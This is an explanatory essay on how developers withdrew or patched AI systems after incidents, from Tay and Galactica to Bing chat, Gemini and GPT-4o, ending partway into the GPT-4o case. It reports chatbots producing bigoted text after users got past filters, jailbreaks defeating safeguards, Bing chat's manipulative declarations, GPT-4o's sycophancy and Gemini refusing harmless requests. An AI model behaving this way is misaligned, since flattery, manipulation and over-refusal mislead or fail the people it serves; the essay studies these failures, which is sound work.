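# Withdrawing AI systems after incidents, from Tay to Galactica, and the later practice of fixing them in place

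## What it means to withdraw an AI system, and what a developer can do instead

In March 2016 Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after it had begun posting abusive messages. In April 2025 OpenAI found a fault in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and removed the update but kept ChatGPT available.

Microsoft withdrew its AI system, meaning it made the whole system unavailable to users. A withdrawal can be permanent or last until the system meets a stated condition. OpenAI fixed its system in place, meaning it changed the deployed system's behavior while people kept access to it. A company that withdraws a system accepts, at least for the moment, that it has no acceptable way to run it, while a company that keeps the system up is relying on its ability to correct or contain the fault.

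Developers can fix a system in place in several ways. A patch is a fix aimed at one reported behavior, such as a new filter rule against a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). A feature restriction switches off or limits one function, such as image generation or very long conversations, and leaves the rest running. A rollback replaces a faulty version of a model with an earlier one so that the product stays available, as OpenAI did when it removed the GPT-4o update.

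For algorithms in general, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) distinguishes repair, which improves an existing system, from abandonment, a decision from above to stop developing, deploying or using a harmful one, usually after complaints from below. Withdrawal is a looser idea than abandonment. Microsoft could take Tay offline and go on building chatbots, and a developer can withdraw a model intending to bring it back within days.

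### What there is to withdraw

"The AI system" can refer to several things, and a company can withdraw one while keeping the others. ChatGPT is a product made up of a website and apps, a set of instructions and filters, and one or more models. OpenAI can retire any of those models without closing the product. Most people encountered Galactica, Meta's model for scientific text, through a public demo, which Meta took down after three days in November 2022. Closing a demo causes little disruption because few people have built anything on it.

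Customers who have written software around a single model version may lose a working application on the day that version is withdrawn, even if ordinary users of the main product notice nothing. These customers reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that act while a model is running, lists retiring a model version and terminating a whole platform as separate powers, alongside two milder ones, slowing down access and suspending a particular customer. Four vendors each offer this set of procedures only in part.

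A withdrawal can also be conditional and limited to one country. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, then restored it that spring once it had remedied several of the violations. The service did not change for users in other countries.

A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are the hardest part to withdraw, because anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off access at any time. If it publishes them, other people's copies will keep working even after it deletes its own and closes its website. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on models with published weights, concludes that nobody can contain these models after release and that others can retrain them to get around the built-in safeguards.

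Incident records often blur these distinctions, which makes withdrawals hard to count. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) started from 9,705 entries in three incident databases and classified the responses that news articles reported. One class covers both the removal of a feature and the withdrawal of an entire service. Its example is OpenAI's decision to change how ChatGPT answers questions about personal difficulties and add reminders to take breaks, which did neither. The Italian block, which cut off a whole country, falls in a different class, for limits on use. Neither class can therefore be used to count withdrawals. Most patches are missing from the data because, as Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge, engineering fixes and retraining usually stay in companies' internal records and don't reach the news.

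### The range of responses

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has produced the most detailed public scheme of what a developer can do after release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew on incident response in cybersecurity to sort the options into five groups.

| Response | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only listed ones | OpenAI's blocking of individual IP addresses |
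| Access frequency limits | Caps the number of prompts, calls, users or applications | A limit on prompts per hour, which slows down automated agents |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Reduces what the model can do or show | A filter that stops malware code or viral genome sequences |
| Use-case restrictions | Rules out certain applications or tools | A ban on high-stakes uses, or no access to web browsing |
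| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts its power, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review | Tay, Galactica, and OpenAI's tool for detecting AI-written text, which the company took offline for low accuracy |

Of the five options, only shutdown is a withdrawal. The other four are fixes in place, although the boundary is not sharp. If a developer keeps a model running for a few hospitals or power companies and cuts off everybody else, that is formally a user-based restriction, but it is a withdrawal for nearly all the model's users. O'Brien and colleagues also allow for shutting down several versions at once, since rolling back to an earlier model may not help if nobody knows whether it shares the problem.

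They meant developers to combine these tools and match them to the danger. In one of their invented scenarios, a company has kept a powerful model safe with input and output filters. Attackers then use another company's leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters, faster than engineers can fix them, and the model starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping access for trusted customers, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and removes the model altogether until it has retrained its defenses. The severity of the fault matters to this decision, but so does the speed of repair. If engineers could have fixed an equally severe fault within an hour, the company might not have had to withdraw the model.

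O'Brien and colleagues apply the scheme only to models whose access is controlled by the developer or another upstream party, such as GPT-4 or Claude behind an API. They exclude openly released models such as BLOOM and Llama 2, for which they regard the restrictions as largely unenforceable. Theft or a leak can suddenly move a model from the first group to the second, and a business partner that holds a copy of the weights has to agree to follow the developer's decisions. Even a fully controlled withdrawal may be effective only for a limited time. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a capability that one company withdraws may soon be available elsewhere.

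### Where a fix can act

O'Brien and colleagues also split the response to an incident into containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which deals with its cause. A developer can contain misuse of a model by disabling the user's account. Remediation takes longer, because the developer has to change the model so that it no longer helps with that kind of request. Whether a fix in place contains the harm or deals with its cause depends largely on which part of the system the developer changes.

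The quickest part to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. It is text, so a new version can go live within hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed the system prompt late that night. Such a change doesn't alter the weights, so the tendency is still in the model and the new instructions work against it. OpenAI described the step as a way to mitigate much of the damage quickly, and began rolling back the update the next day.

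A classifier also leaves the main model unchanged. It is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and can block them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that collects newly discovered jailbreaks and uses them to update both its classifiers and the assistant itself every 24 hours. That figure is a design assumption, not a measurement from a real company, but it shows how quickly a developer would aim to update such a defense. Classifiers suit content that is recognizable in a single exchange, such as instructions for a weapon. They are poorly suited to a fault like GPT-4o's excessive flattery and agreement with users, because any one flattering answer may be harmless.

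Fine-tuning, further training of an existing model, does change the weights. It is usually the slowest route, because the developer has to train a new version and then test it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year or so after its launch, each with new training on top of the base model. An emergency fix could presumably go faster than that, but rushing is risky because retraining a model to remove one fault can introduce another. OpenAI's faulty April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into flattery.

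Changing the weights also does not guarantee that the behavior is gone. One standard technique rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer. O'Brien and colleagues note that this steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the underlying capability, so a user who finds the right prompt may still be able to use it.

A developer can roll a model back to an earlier version, whose behavior it already knows, without understanding the fault in the newer one. For GPT-4o this took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to the need to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Rollback replaces the faulty weights without repairing them, and it works only if an earlier version is acceptable, which may mean only that it is less bad. When OpenAI announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it was still testing new fixes for the flattery. Experts who spoke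 to Fortune (2025) doubted that small interventions would be enough and expected a full solution to need substantial changes in how developers train models.

### Three kinds of confidence

A developer that leaves a faulty system running may believe that it can remove the behavior, or only that it can limit the harm while the behavior persists, or that it can catch the next failure quickly, whatever that turns out to be. A public statement that "we have fixed the issue" can rest on any of these beliefs, and each needs different evidence.

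Removing a behavior from the model is the most demanding option, because the developer has to show that the behavior does not return under prompts nobody has tried yet. A model that passes every existing test may still produce it when given a new prompt.

A developer can limit harm with filters, account bans and usage caps that work often enough, without making any claim about the model's inner tendencies. Companies now layer these safeguards so that one failure does not undo the whole defense, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that attacks succeeded less often over 2025. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a safeguard that looks strong in a single test can still be weak against a persistent attacker.

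Quick detection is a separate matter. *Rapid Response* (2024), a study of how to block new jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, says the benefit depends on finding the jailbreak before malicious users exploit it and updating the system promptly. The benefit also depends on the stakes. Catching a failure after two days is tolerable if the failure is flattery, but of little use if one successful jailbreak is enough for a catastrophe. The GPT-4o case shows that a developer can detect a failure it did not foresee. OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked flattery, but the company recognized the problem from early usage and user feedback. The rollback is good evidence that OpenAI could reverse a visible mistake within days, but very weak evidence that it knew how to train the flattery out.

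Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use safety cases to set out why they believe a system is safe, so that others can check their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting, either during training or in use. Engineers in older industries maintain the safety case from early development until they decommission the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI developers and researchers for concentrating on the moment of deployment instead.

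The example by Clymer and colleagues does cover what happens after that moment, and it makes the speed of correction an explicit claim. Their hypothetical developer sets a maximum acceptable risk, T, and promises to correct the deployment within a certain time of seeing risk climb towards T. They use one month as an arbitrary stand-in. If R(t) is a cautious estimate of the risk at time t, and τ is the time a correction takes, the argument requires R(t + τ) < T. This means the risk must still be acceptable at the end of the repair period, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working today. A developer that repairs slowly therefore has to keep a wider margin. The argument rests on limiting harm and catching failures in time, and doesn't require removing the dangerous capability from the model. If hardening the safeguards is not enough, the extreme measure is to restrict access to the whole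 assistant.

Arguments of this kind are fragile because every step has to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case with just seven components. If the components were independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each one. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about future events.

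One of those claims was that the developer would take the system offline within a day if the argument for its safety failed. The case as a whole followed a template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which set no deadline but called for an emergency protocol to take a failing system offline promptly. The template also listed defeaters for this part of the argument, meaning findings that give reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. These included the possibility that harm could spread faster than monitoring detects it, and developers' strong incentives against shutting down a model or withdrawing it from the market. Barrett and colleagues asked a simulated panel of experts, made up of 50 copies of a small language model, how likely the incentive problem was to be real, and got an answer of 67%. That number is worth little because it is one model's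 opinion repeated 50 times. A more serious difficulty is that readers can't accept the one-day claim without predicting whether executives would bear the cost of a shutdown, and a successful drill of the emergency procedure does not settle that.

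## Two full takedowns and a return: Tay, Galactica and Lee Luda

Microsoft, Meta and the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab each released a language system to the public and took it down within three weeks because of what it wrote. Microsoft never brought Tay back, and Meta's Galactica demo stayed down. Scatter Lab relaunched its chatbot, Lee Luda, 21 months later, so its case can help show whether withdrawing a system can be a step towards repairing it.

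### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay wrote in the style of a teenage girl, and Microsoft wanted it to learn from the people it talked to. Its profile read "the more you talk the smarter Tay gets", according to the technology site Neowin. Microsoft had been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014, and used Tay to test whether the idea would work in a very different culture.

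Microsoft had prepared for abuse. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* that it had implemented a lot of filtering, run user studies with varied groups of people and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. Some of the filtering was visible to users. Tay gave a safe, canned reply when they raised certain sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014.

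Users got past these defenses within hours. They produced many of the most offensive tweets by telling Tay to repeat what they said. Microsoft never disclosed whether it had built in this "repeat after me" function or Tay had learned it from users. Tay also posted offensive tweets without being told to repeat anything. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Many of the people who started the hostile conversations came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, according to Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

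An engineer can quickly switch off a repeat function, but it is harder to remove what a bot has learned from a day of hostile conversation. If the bot keeps learning from the same users, it can pick up the same things again.

Microsoft deleted offensive tweets while Tay was still online, and a series of nearly identical replies on one topic led a reporter to suspect that staff were also editing the bot's answers. But Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, roughly 100 a minute, which is far more than a team could check by hand. Microsoft then suspended it. Tay was new, so there was no earlier public version to roll back to.

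Microsoft suspended the whole chatbot. Only the Twitter account remained, and for a while anyone who wrote to it got a message that Tay was offline for updates. But Microsoft kept XiaoIce running in China, so it had clearly not decided that chatbots of this type were too dangerous to run. Lee wrote that about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, but Vanian reported that it had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them.

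Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese censorship protected XiaoIce. Censors removed provocative messages, and users held back for fear of losing their accounts. Bright offered this as an intuition, and it remains untested. If he is right, Microsoft could learn very little from XiaoIce's good record about how Tay would fare on Twitter, because others were doing much of the filtering in China.

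Microsoft first said in a short statement that it was "making some adjustments". Lee's later post blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users and admitted a "critical oversight" in the company's preparations for that specific attack, without saying what the oversight was. He wrote that Tay would return "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent" that conflicted with Microsoft's principles and values.

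That condition concerns Microsoft's foresight more than Tay's behavior. Lee set no test for Tay to pass and no date for its return, and nobody outside the company could have judged whether Microsoft had met the condition. He also wrote that Microsoft could not fully predict how people would misuse a system without learning from mistakes, and that good AI takes repeated trials with large numbers of people, "often in public forums". If developers learn to anticipate malicious users mainly by meeting them, keeping Tay offline removed the main way for Microsoft to gain the confidence Lee required. His announcement of the withdrawal already contained the main argument for correcting systems while the public uses them.

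Tay reappeared on March 30, five days after Lee's post. It tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reported that these messages took over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing (*Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter*, The Star, 2016). It took the bot down again and made the account private. The accident shows that Microsoft was still working on a repair, but gives little indication of whether the repair was succeeding. Tay did not go back to racist tweets during its brief return, but it failed in a new way.

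Microsoft did not try again in public with Tay. In December 2016 it released a similar successor called Zo, at first only on the messaging app Kik. In July 2017, about 16 months after Microsoft withdrew Tay, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was violent. This time Microsoft left the chatbot running. A year later Zo would not discuss the Qur'an, the Torah or the Middle East even in neutral terms, although it would talk about Christianity. That looks like a crude patch, though Microsoft may have had some of those blocks in place from the start. The company closed Zo one platform at a time during 2019.

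### Galactica

Galactica was a language model for science, built by the Papers with Code team at Meta and described in *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022). The team trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. The rest included code, reference works and databases of proteins and chemicals. Most language models of the time were trained on large amounts of unselected web text, and the team wanted to see whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work better. It did on some tests, including one on recalling equations, where Galactica scored 68.2% against 49.0% for the latest version of GPT-3. Galactica also suggested citations for passages of text more accurately than the search tools the team compared it with. Taylor and colleagues presented it as a possible "new interface for science" that might take over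 much of the work of search engines.

Galactica's developers at Meta knew that it would sometimes make things up. They wrote that a model which stores facts in its weights may blend them together. The surviving model card, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, summarizes the model's uses and limits. It warns that Galactica is often prone to hallucination, or presenting false statements as fact, and that training on good academic sources does not prevent this. It also advises against using the model in a product without safeguards.

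Meta opened the public demo on November 15, 2022. Scientists soon found that it cited nonexistent papers, sometimes under the names of real authors. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ran several tests and wrote on Twitter, as Vice reported, "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." The AI researcher Gary Marcus estimated that 85% of an encyclopedia-style article it wrote about him was wrong. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, asked it about their own fields and found that it used the right vocabulary but made errors in the details, such as confusing two related algorithms. They argued that anyone who could spot these errors would not have needed the explanation.

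Black worried more about what would happen to the text afterwards. In The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he predicted that invented references would end up in real submissions and then in the papers that cited those submissions, and he thought a warning about hallucination was not enough to prevent this.

The demo's filters blocked legitimate research topics and let dangerous text through. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* reports that the demo refused to write about naked mole rats but gave simple instructions for making a fertilizer bomb. Tightening the filter to stop more dangerous or offensive text would also have blocked more legitimate science, and loosening it would have had the opposite effect. Ross Taylor, who led the research, later recalled that the team's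 list of blocked words had itself caused a backlash.

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, November 17, about two days after it opened. Most accounts say three days, presumably because it was online on three calendar dates.

Meta took down only the Galactica demo. "Our models are available for researchers who want to learn more," the team wrote on Twitter. Some coverage described this as access on request, but others found that anyone could still get the model. In 2026 the largest version was still on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, with 701 downloads in a month. The takedown therefore did little to address Black's fear of fake papers, since anyone with suitable hardware and some technical skill could still produce them. It mainly protected casual visitors, who might have mistaken the website for a reliable reference tool.

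In its announcement, the team thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", but gave no reason for the takedown and set no condition for a return. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more irritated. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he tweeted. He argued that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product, and that it would help scientists write in the way that driver assistance helps people drive. He also pointed out that the mass misuse of language models that critics had long predicted had mostly not happened.

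Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, later gave VentureBeat (2023) a fuller explanation. She said Meta had removed the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She described Galactica as a research project that the public had judged as a product, and said Meta had misjudged the public's expectations and released it without a guide to responsible use. She also said that it hallucinated less than other models. If that is true, a high hallucination rate alone can't explain why Meta withdrew it.

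Taylor's account was more self-critical. In a comment republished by Willison (2023), he wrote that eight people had built Galactica, far fewer than on comparable projects, and that they were overstretched and released a base model "without checks". A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The team had put four warnings about hallucination on the demo and trusted people to try it in good faith. They also wanted to see what scientists would ask and use the questions in later training. Lee had made a similar case for learning in public, but Meta took the demo down after two days.

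Taylor told Nathan Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the demo's temperature setting had made the invented citations worse. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, and the team had raised it to 0.7 to make the prose read better. They could have quickly lowered it again, which would probably have reduced the fake citations but not ended them, because the model card does not guarantee truthful output at any setting.

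At the time, no one knew how to stop language models from making up facts. Andrew Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, explained that developers train these models to produce likely text, and a model can do well by that measure while inventing plausible facts. He thought the technical path to factual output was "not yet clear" and would probably need new training objectives or new designs. Taylor doubted that a better model would have saved the demo, because so much of the reaction was to Meta. He also told Lambert that people would be astonished if they knew the undisclosed "true reasons" for the takedown, so the public explanations may leave out something important.

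The demo had not returned a year later, though Meta had become much more active in language models. According to Fortune (2023), Meta defended both Galactica and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it had released in August 2022, by saying that they had generated feedback for improving later systems. When Meta released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it, which LeCun said was because of the hostility Galactica had met. Someone leaked the weights about a week later. Meta had changed how it released models, but language models still made things up, including ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks after the Galactica takedown and kept online.

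### Lee Luda

Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, and it quickly became popular. In early 2021, Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) reported 400,000 users, while The Star's *S. Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021) reported more than 750,000. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, later put the total at 820,000.

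Lee Luda made bigoted remarks about sexual minorities, disabled people and the #MeToo movement, and users posted screenshots of sexual conversations with it. People also discovered that Scatter Lab had based Luda's conversational style on private messages from another of its apps, Science of Love, which analyzed a couple's messages on the chat service KakaoTalk to estimate how fond they were of each other. Many of the people who had written the messages said they had never agreed to this use.

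Scatter Lab had tested Luda for about six months with some 2,000 people. Kim told Kim Jung-min and Sarah Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that staff picked out biased and violent words from the test conversations and banned the chatbot from using them. The list was too short, because 820,000 people went on to talk to Luda and found many other ways to draw out discriminatory remarks. A list of words also can't catch a sentence that is discriminatory only in context, such as Kim's example, "I don't like that person".

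The company suspended the service on January 12, 2021, after 20 days. The day before, according to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, it had apologized for the discriminatory remarks and said that it planned "to return after a period of service improvement". Like Microsoft, it did not say when the service would return or what test it would have to pass first.

Scatter Lab removed more than Microsoft or Meta did. According to Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, it decided on January 15 that once the authorities had finished investigating, it would destroy both Luda's conversation database and the model trained on it. By August it said it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected in developing Luda. It kept Science of Love running and began asking the service's users again for consent to use their messages.

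South Korea's data protection regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, in April 2021. It found eight violations of privacy law, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* calls the decision the regulator's first sanction of an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The company had used about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 people without measures such as deletion or encryption, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. This is hard to reconcile with Kim's claim that the company had de-identified the data very strictly. The fine came more than three months after the suspension, so the regulator did not order the takedown, although an investigation was already likely when the company suspended the chatbot.

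Luda officially returned on October 27, 2022, on Scatter Lab's own app instead of Facebook Messenger. Seungjin Lee of the newspaper Asia Economy reported that the rebuilt version used a new model, Luda Gen1, which composed its replies during the conversation. Scatter Lab had discarded all the old training data. The new data did not identify anyone's gender or age, which the company hoped would reduce bias, and a separate model checked users' messages for sexual content, aggression and prejudice, according to Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. During the rebuild, Kim had also promised that three people would check each piece of data for discrimination.

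The second Luda was a more thorough repair than a patch. It used a classifier, which can take some account of context, instead of a list of banned words, and its model and underlying data were also new. It is unclear whether it was the same system as the first Luda in anything but name and persona. Microsoft also replaced Tay with a similar chatbot in under nine months, but named it Zo. If Microsoft had called it "Tay 2.0", people might now say that Tay came back.

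The relaunch was a commercial success, and Scatter Lab evidently won back users. The company says that Luda has had about two million users and more than a billion conversations, though its figures do not separate the two versions. *Gen Z picks Zeta* (Jie, 2025) cites industry data that Scatter Lab's later app, Zeta, became the most-used AI chatbot in South Korea, ahead of ChatGPT. These numbers do not measure how often the second Luda made bigoted remarks. Testing the repair would require giving both versions the same hostile prompts, which is impossible because Scatter Lab destroyed the first one.

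### Why the developers did not fix them in place

Microsoft seems to have believed it could fix the vulnerability Tay's attackers had found, and Lee wrote that his team was already working on it. But the company lacked confidence that it could prevent the next attack, which was a serious problem because Tay posted so quickly. At 100 tweets a minute, a failure that staff noticed after ten minutes would have produced about 1,000 public posts under Microsoft's name. Quick detection helps much less when a bot posts publicly than when it answers people in private.

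No one could fix Galactica's central fault in 2022, but that alone does not explain the takedown. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later, it acknowledged that the same fault was "challenging" to fix, yet it left the product up. Galactica's purpose probably explains some of the difference, because people judged a tool for science by its accuracy, while ChatGPT's users could enjoy it for conversation and drafting.

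Meta's reputation probably explains more of the reaction. Ng thought that widespread distrust of the company had made the criticism harsher, and that a lesser-known or more trusted firm would have had more leeway. He pointed to Stability AI, which had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. Taylor also said that the 2016 US election was still on people's minds and that a breakthrough in language models was never going to start at a company with Meta's reputation. Taylor had an obvious interest in blaming the reception instead of the model, but Ng did not, and Ng also said he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened.

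Scatter Lab could perhaps have dealt with Luda's bigoted remarks by adding to its list of banned words while the service ran, as it had during testing. But no filter could resolve the privacy complaint, because Luda was built from messages that people had not agreed to share. The company had to replace the data and retrain the model, which made a withdrawal harder to avoid than with Tay or Galactica.

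The failures were easy to understand and spread as screenshots, so embarrassment pushed all three companies toward withdrawal. Their systems differed more in value. Tay was an experiment and Galactica was a research demo by eight people, and few users depended on either. Luda was Scatter Lab's best-known product, and after the suspension people wrote to the company to say they had lost a friend. One person asked what they would do without Luda, who had remembered their birthday when their own parents had not. Kim cited those letters as a reason to rebuild, and the company also had a strong commercial reason. Microsoft and Meta had less to lose and moved on to their next systems, while Scatter Lab rebuilt Luda. In these cases, the developer's decision to repair a withdrawn system was tied to the product's value at least as closely as to the difficulty of the fault.

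## Incidents in which the system stayed up

Three months before Meta took down the Galactica demo, it left another language model online even though that model was making offensive and false remarks. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI later made similar choices with more valuable products. Their changes ranged from limiting the length of conversations to replacing a version of a model, and most of each product stayed available throughout.

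### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened a public demo of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, on August 5, 2022. Like Microsoft with Tay, Meta wanted its bot to learn from the people who talked to it, but it expected some of them to be hostile. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes training methods that discard or give less weight to feedback from users who behave suspiciously, and a design in which a classifier has to agree with the language model on each sentence. Meta saved the conversations for later rounds of training, which gave it time to sort the hostile ones from the rest. Only adults in the United States could use the demo. They had to accept that the bot was for research and entertainment and might make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to provoke it on purpose.

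The bot produced offensive statements within days. Fortune (2022) reported on a screenshot that appeared to show it writing that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich", and Information Age reported that it had claimed Donald Trump was still president.

Meta first responded publicly on August 8, three days after the launch, by defending the demo. Joelle Pineau, who would later explain the Galactica takedown, wrote that the offensive replies were painful to see but that public demos were important for building robust chatbots. She announced no change to the bot. She reported that users had rated 260,000 of its messages and flagged 0.11% of them as inappropriate, which comes to fewer than 300 messages.

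The rate Pineau published was probably too low, because it depended on which users bothered to flag a message and what they found offensive. Meta's researchers later paid crowdworkers to judge conversations from the demo. Xu, Ju and colleagues reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that 0.6% of the bot's replies were inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in hostile ones. About 30% of participants had been hostile. The crowdworkers' figures are roughly 5 and 22 times Pineau's, though the samples differed.

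Meta eventually tried to repair the model. Xu and colleagues used the demo's conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x, with a method that raises the probability of replies people liked and lowers the probability of those they disliked. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, and it also gave safer replies in difficult conversations. The team that built the model ran these tests, and even a large improvement in the average does not rule out any particular remark.

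Meta had said at the launch that safety "remains an open problem", so it was keeping the bot online because bad replies were rare and users had accepted a warning, not because it thought it could remove the behavior. Galactica later carried warnings too, but people judged that scientific tool more strictly than a chatbot meant for entertainment.

### Bing chat

Microsoft took a more active approach with the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It opened the chatbot to a limited group of testers in more than 169 countries, and within about a week some of them were publishing alarming conversations. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him, and insisted that he did not love his wife. It also told a reporter from The Verge that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their webcams, according to *Bing Unbound*, a collection of such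 exchanges.

Microsoft first explained the problem on the night of Wednesday, February 15, GeekWire reported, the day before Roose's column about the conversation. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. It thought that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft did not yet announce a limit, but it repeated Peter Lee's argument after Tay that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab".

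Two days later, on February 17, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. TechHQ's *ChatGPT* dates this to ten days after the company unveiled the product. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier text so it could no longer influence the replies. Search and short chats continued as before.

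The cap restricted a feature without changing the model's tendencies. If long conversations set off the strange replies, ending every conversation early would prevent most of them, whatever their cause inside the model. Most users also lost little. Microsoft said that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is a poor measure of how many people the cap affected, since a conversation of 12 messages would also have run into it.

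Some of those people complained, and Microsoft acknowledged that many wanted longer chats back. It described the problem as "a handful of cases" of a kind that internal testing would not typically find. It raised the limit to six turns, added a counter of remaining turns, and let users choose a style of reply. By March 25 the limit was 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

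By late March the limit was 20 turns, more than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first located the trouble, so the cap alone was no longer keeping conversations out of that range. Microsoft had either improved something else or decided to tolerate an occasional odd conversation. The gradual loosening suggests that the behavior had not returned on a large scale, but this is weak evidence, because users were also pressing Microsoft to lift the limit.

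### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. About three weeks later, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures in which Gemini had varied people's ethnicity in settings where that made no sense. Some also complained that it avoided showing white people. Google paused all generation of images of people on February 22, the same week the pictures went viral, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported. Users could still chat with Gemini and ask it for other pictures.

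The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, named two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

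Those two faults needed different fixes, which may be why Google did not try a quick patch. An instruction to follow the user's description more literally might have corrected the historical pictures, but it could also have brought back the uniform ones that the tuning was meant to prevent, and it would not have affected the refusals. Raghavan said that Google would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. Like Lee in 2016, he gave no date and no standard that outsiders could check.

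Google's decision to pause Gemini's pictures of people amounted to a small withdrawal. The pause stopped the historically absurd pictures while it lasted, but it did not show whether Google could fix the problem. Raghavan wrote that he could not promise Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results, but he could promise that Google would "continue to take action whenever we identify an issue".

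### GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, intended to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. Instead, the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whatever they said. VentureBeat (2025) collected examples that were spreading online. In one, ChatGPT said that a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, it praised the clarity of a user pretending to have paranoid delusions.

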